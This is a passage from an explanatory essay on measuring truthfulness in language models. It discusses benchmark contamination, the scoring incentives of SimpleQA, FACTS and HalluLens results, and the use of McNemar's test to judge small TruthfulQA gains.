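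Finally, models may have memorised the questions. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) asked models to guess a hidden answer option, and Gemma-7B's guesses on TruthfulQA were close enough to the originals to count as contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides stronger evidence for other benchmarks. The researchers gave four public base models a few test questions and let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, along with their answers. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last.

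TruthfulQA was not one of the 20, but the result means a developer can't assume a public base model is uncontaminated. Contamination doesn't automatically favour structure, because the model with trees and the text-only baseline start from the same parameters. But it can hide a real gain if the base model already recites the right answers, or create a false one if the new training data contains test questions. The developer should run the same recitation check on both models and exclude any leaked question from both scores.

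### Tests for short, long and source-based answers

TruthfulQA is still useful for checking whether a model repeats misconceptions, as long as the answers are free-form and refusals are reported. Other tests are better for other kinds of false statements.

For short factual answers, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up an earlier OpenAI benchmark by removing wrong labels and repeated questions, leaving 1,000. The best model at its release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 55.6. Here F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

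F1 = 2C / (N + A),

where C is the number of correct answers, A the number of attempts and N the number of questions. The technical report *Thomson* (2026) describes refusing under this score as "neither free nor fatal". In fact it still rewards a lot of guessing. An attempt with probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is greater than F1/2. A model with an F1 of 60% gains by guessing whenever it is more than 30% confident, so the developer should publish the separate counts as well.

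*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports enough to recover those counts. Its short-answer test has 2,104 questions, half of them kept private to limit contamination. A separate test measures whether long answers stay within a supplied document. The table shows percentages from December 2025, so it doesn't include today's strongest models. The share of false answers is 100 minus the two columns before it, so it includes a few answers that the grader could not classify.

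| Model | Short answers: correct | Declined | False | Source-based answers: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 74.2 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 58.3 |

o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 on short answers, but it also gave false answers to 10 percentage points more of the questions. GPT-5 mini gave the fewest false answers of all, mainly because it declined two-thirds of the questions. It was the most truthful model in the table and the least useful for learning facts.

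But this test is a poor choice for a small open model. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five strong open-weight models had all answered incorrectly, so a small model would probably start with a score near zero. *HalluLens* includes a more suitable test. Each run generates 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia at ten levels of difficulty, which makes the questions harder to memorise. Scores varied by about one percentage point between runs, so the developer should generate the questions once and give every version of the model the same set.

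Long answers are harder to grade because a paragraph can mix true and false claims. *HalluLens* has 250 prompts that test long answers. A language model splits each answer into claims, and another step checks them against Wikipedia. The main scores are the share of claims that Wikipedia supports and the number of supported claims up to a target of 32, so a model can't do well by writing one safe sentence. GPT-4o, the best of 13 older models, had 71% of its claims supported. Wanner and colleagues found that, on a similar test, the same texts got different scores depending on how they were split into claims. A developer should therefore split the answers from every version of a model in the same way, and check that the splitter doesn't work better on one version's style.

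For source-based answers, the natural choice for testing methods that parse a document or turn it into triples is FACTS Grounding, which has 860 items with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. It can't replace a test of factual knowledge, because a model can do better on one and worse on the other. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on short answers but 5 points lower on source-based ones. The 95% margins for these scores are about 2 points, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

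### Eighteen answers out of 817

Parser-based rewriting raised one chat model's share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 60.6% to 62.8%, or from about 495 questions to 513. The strength of this evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if the method made 18 false answers true and changed nothing else, but the same net gain could easily be noise if the method also made dozens of true answers false.

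McNemar's test makes this precise. It leaves out every question that both versions answered truthfully or both answered falsely, and calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c),

where b is the number of answers that changed from false to true and c is the number that changed from true to false. If the method made no difference, each changed answer would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The number of changed answers is not public in this case, so the counts in the table are assumptions. All three rows have the same net gain of 18.

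| False to true | True to false | Total changed | Statistic | p | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 18 | 18.00 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| 50 | 32 | 82 | 3.95 | 0.047 | 0.06 |
| 90 | 72 | 162 | 2.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

With 82 changed answers, the gain barely reaches the usual 5% threshold, and it misses the threshold in the exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities instead of approximating them. With 162 changed answers, a net difference of at least 18 would occur by chance roughly one time in six. The published percentages are the same in every row, so readers can't tell from them which case is correct.

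The same problem arises with methods that don't use linguistic structure. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) adjusted a model's next-token choices using examples of truthful answers. On 417 TruthfulQA questions, the share of true answers from a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 49.6% to 52.0%, a net gain of about 10 answers. If 35 answers had improved and 25 had become worse, p would be about 0.20. They checked their results with a second automatic judge, which is good practice but doesn't rule out chance as the explanation for the gain.

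Researchers should therefore publish the grade of every answer under every condition, including refusals. This is practical, since Namjoo and colleagues released their models' predictions for individual items. Item-level results also reduce the amount of human grading needed. Graders who don't know which version wrote which answer can check the pairs whose grades changed, plus a random sample of the rest in case the judge missed some changes, instead of all 817 pairs.

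A larger set of questions is often necessary too. If 10% of answers change, about 1,600 questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.2 points, and about twice as many if 20% change. McNemar's test also covers only one pair of trained models. With several seeds, the developer can average each question's score over the runs, then repeatedly resample both the runs and the questions to estimate the uncertainty.

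### Reading a published claim

Most papers won't follow the whole protocol, but the missing control is usually easy to identify from what the researchers added and what they measured.

| What the researchers added | What they measured | Control to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A parser-based rewrite of the question | True answers on TruthfulQA | A plain rewrite without a parser, and the refusal rate |
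| Meaning graphs in fine-tuning data | Accuracy on language tasks | A text-only model with equal tuning, and a test of false statements |
| Brackets in pretraining text | Average multiple-choice score | Pause tokens, and a plain-text model with the same total computation |
| Trees through a separate path | Choosing grammatical sentences | Neutral word groups of similar size, and free-form factual questions |
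| Facts in several phrase orders | Recall of reversed facts | Arbitrary blocks of words, and questions about who did what to whom |
| Logical rules between facts | Contradictions | The same trusted facts without the rules, and factual accuracy |
| Text rewritten as code | Agreement with a source | Training on the same passages without code |
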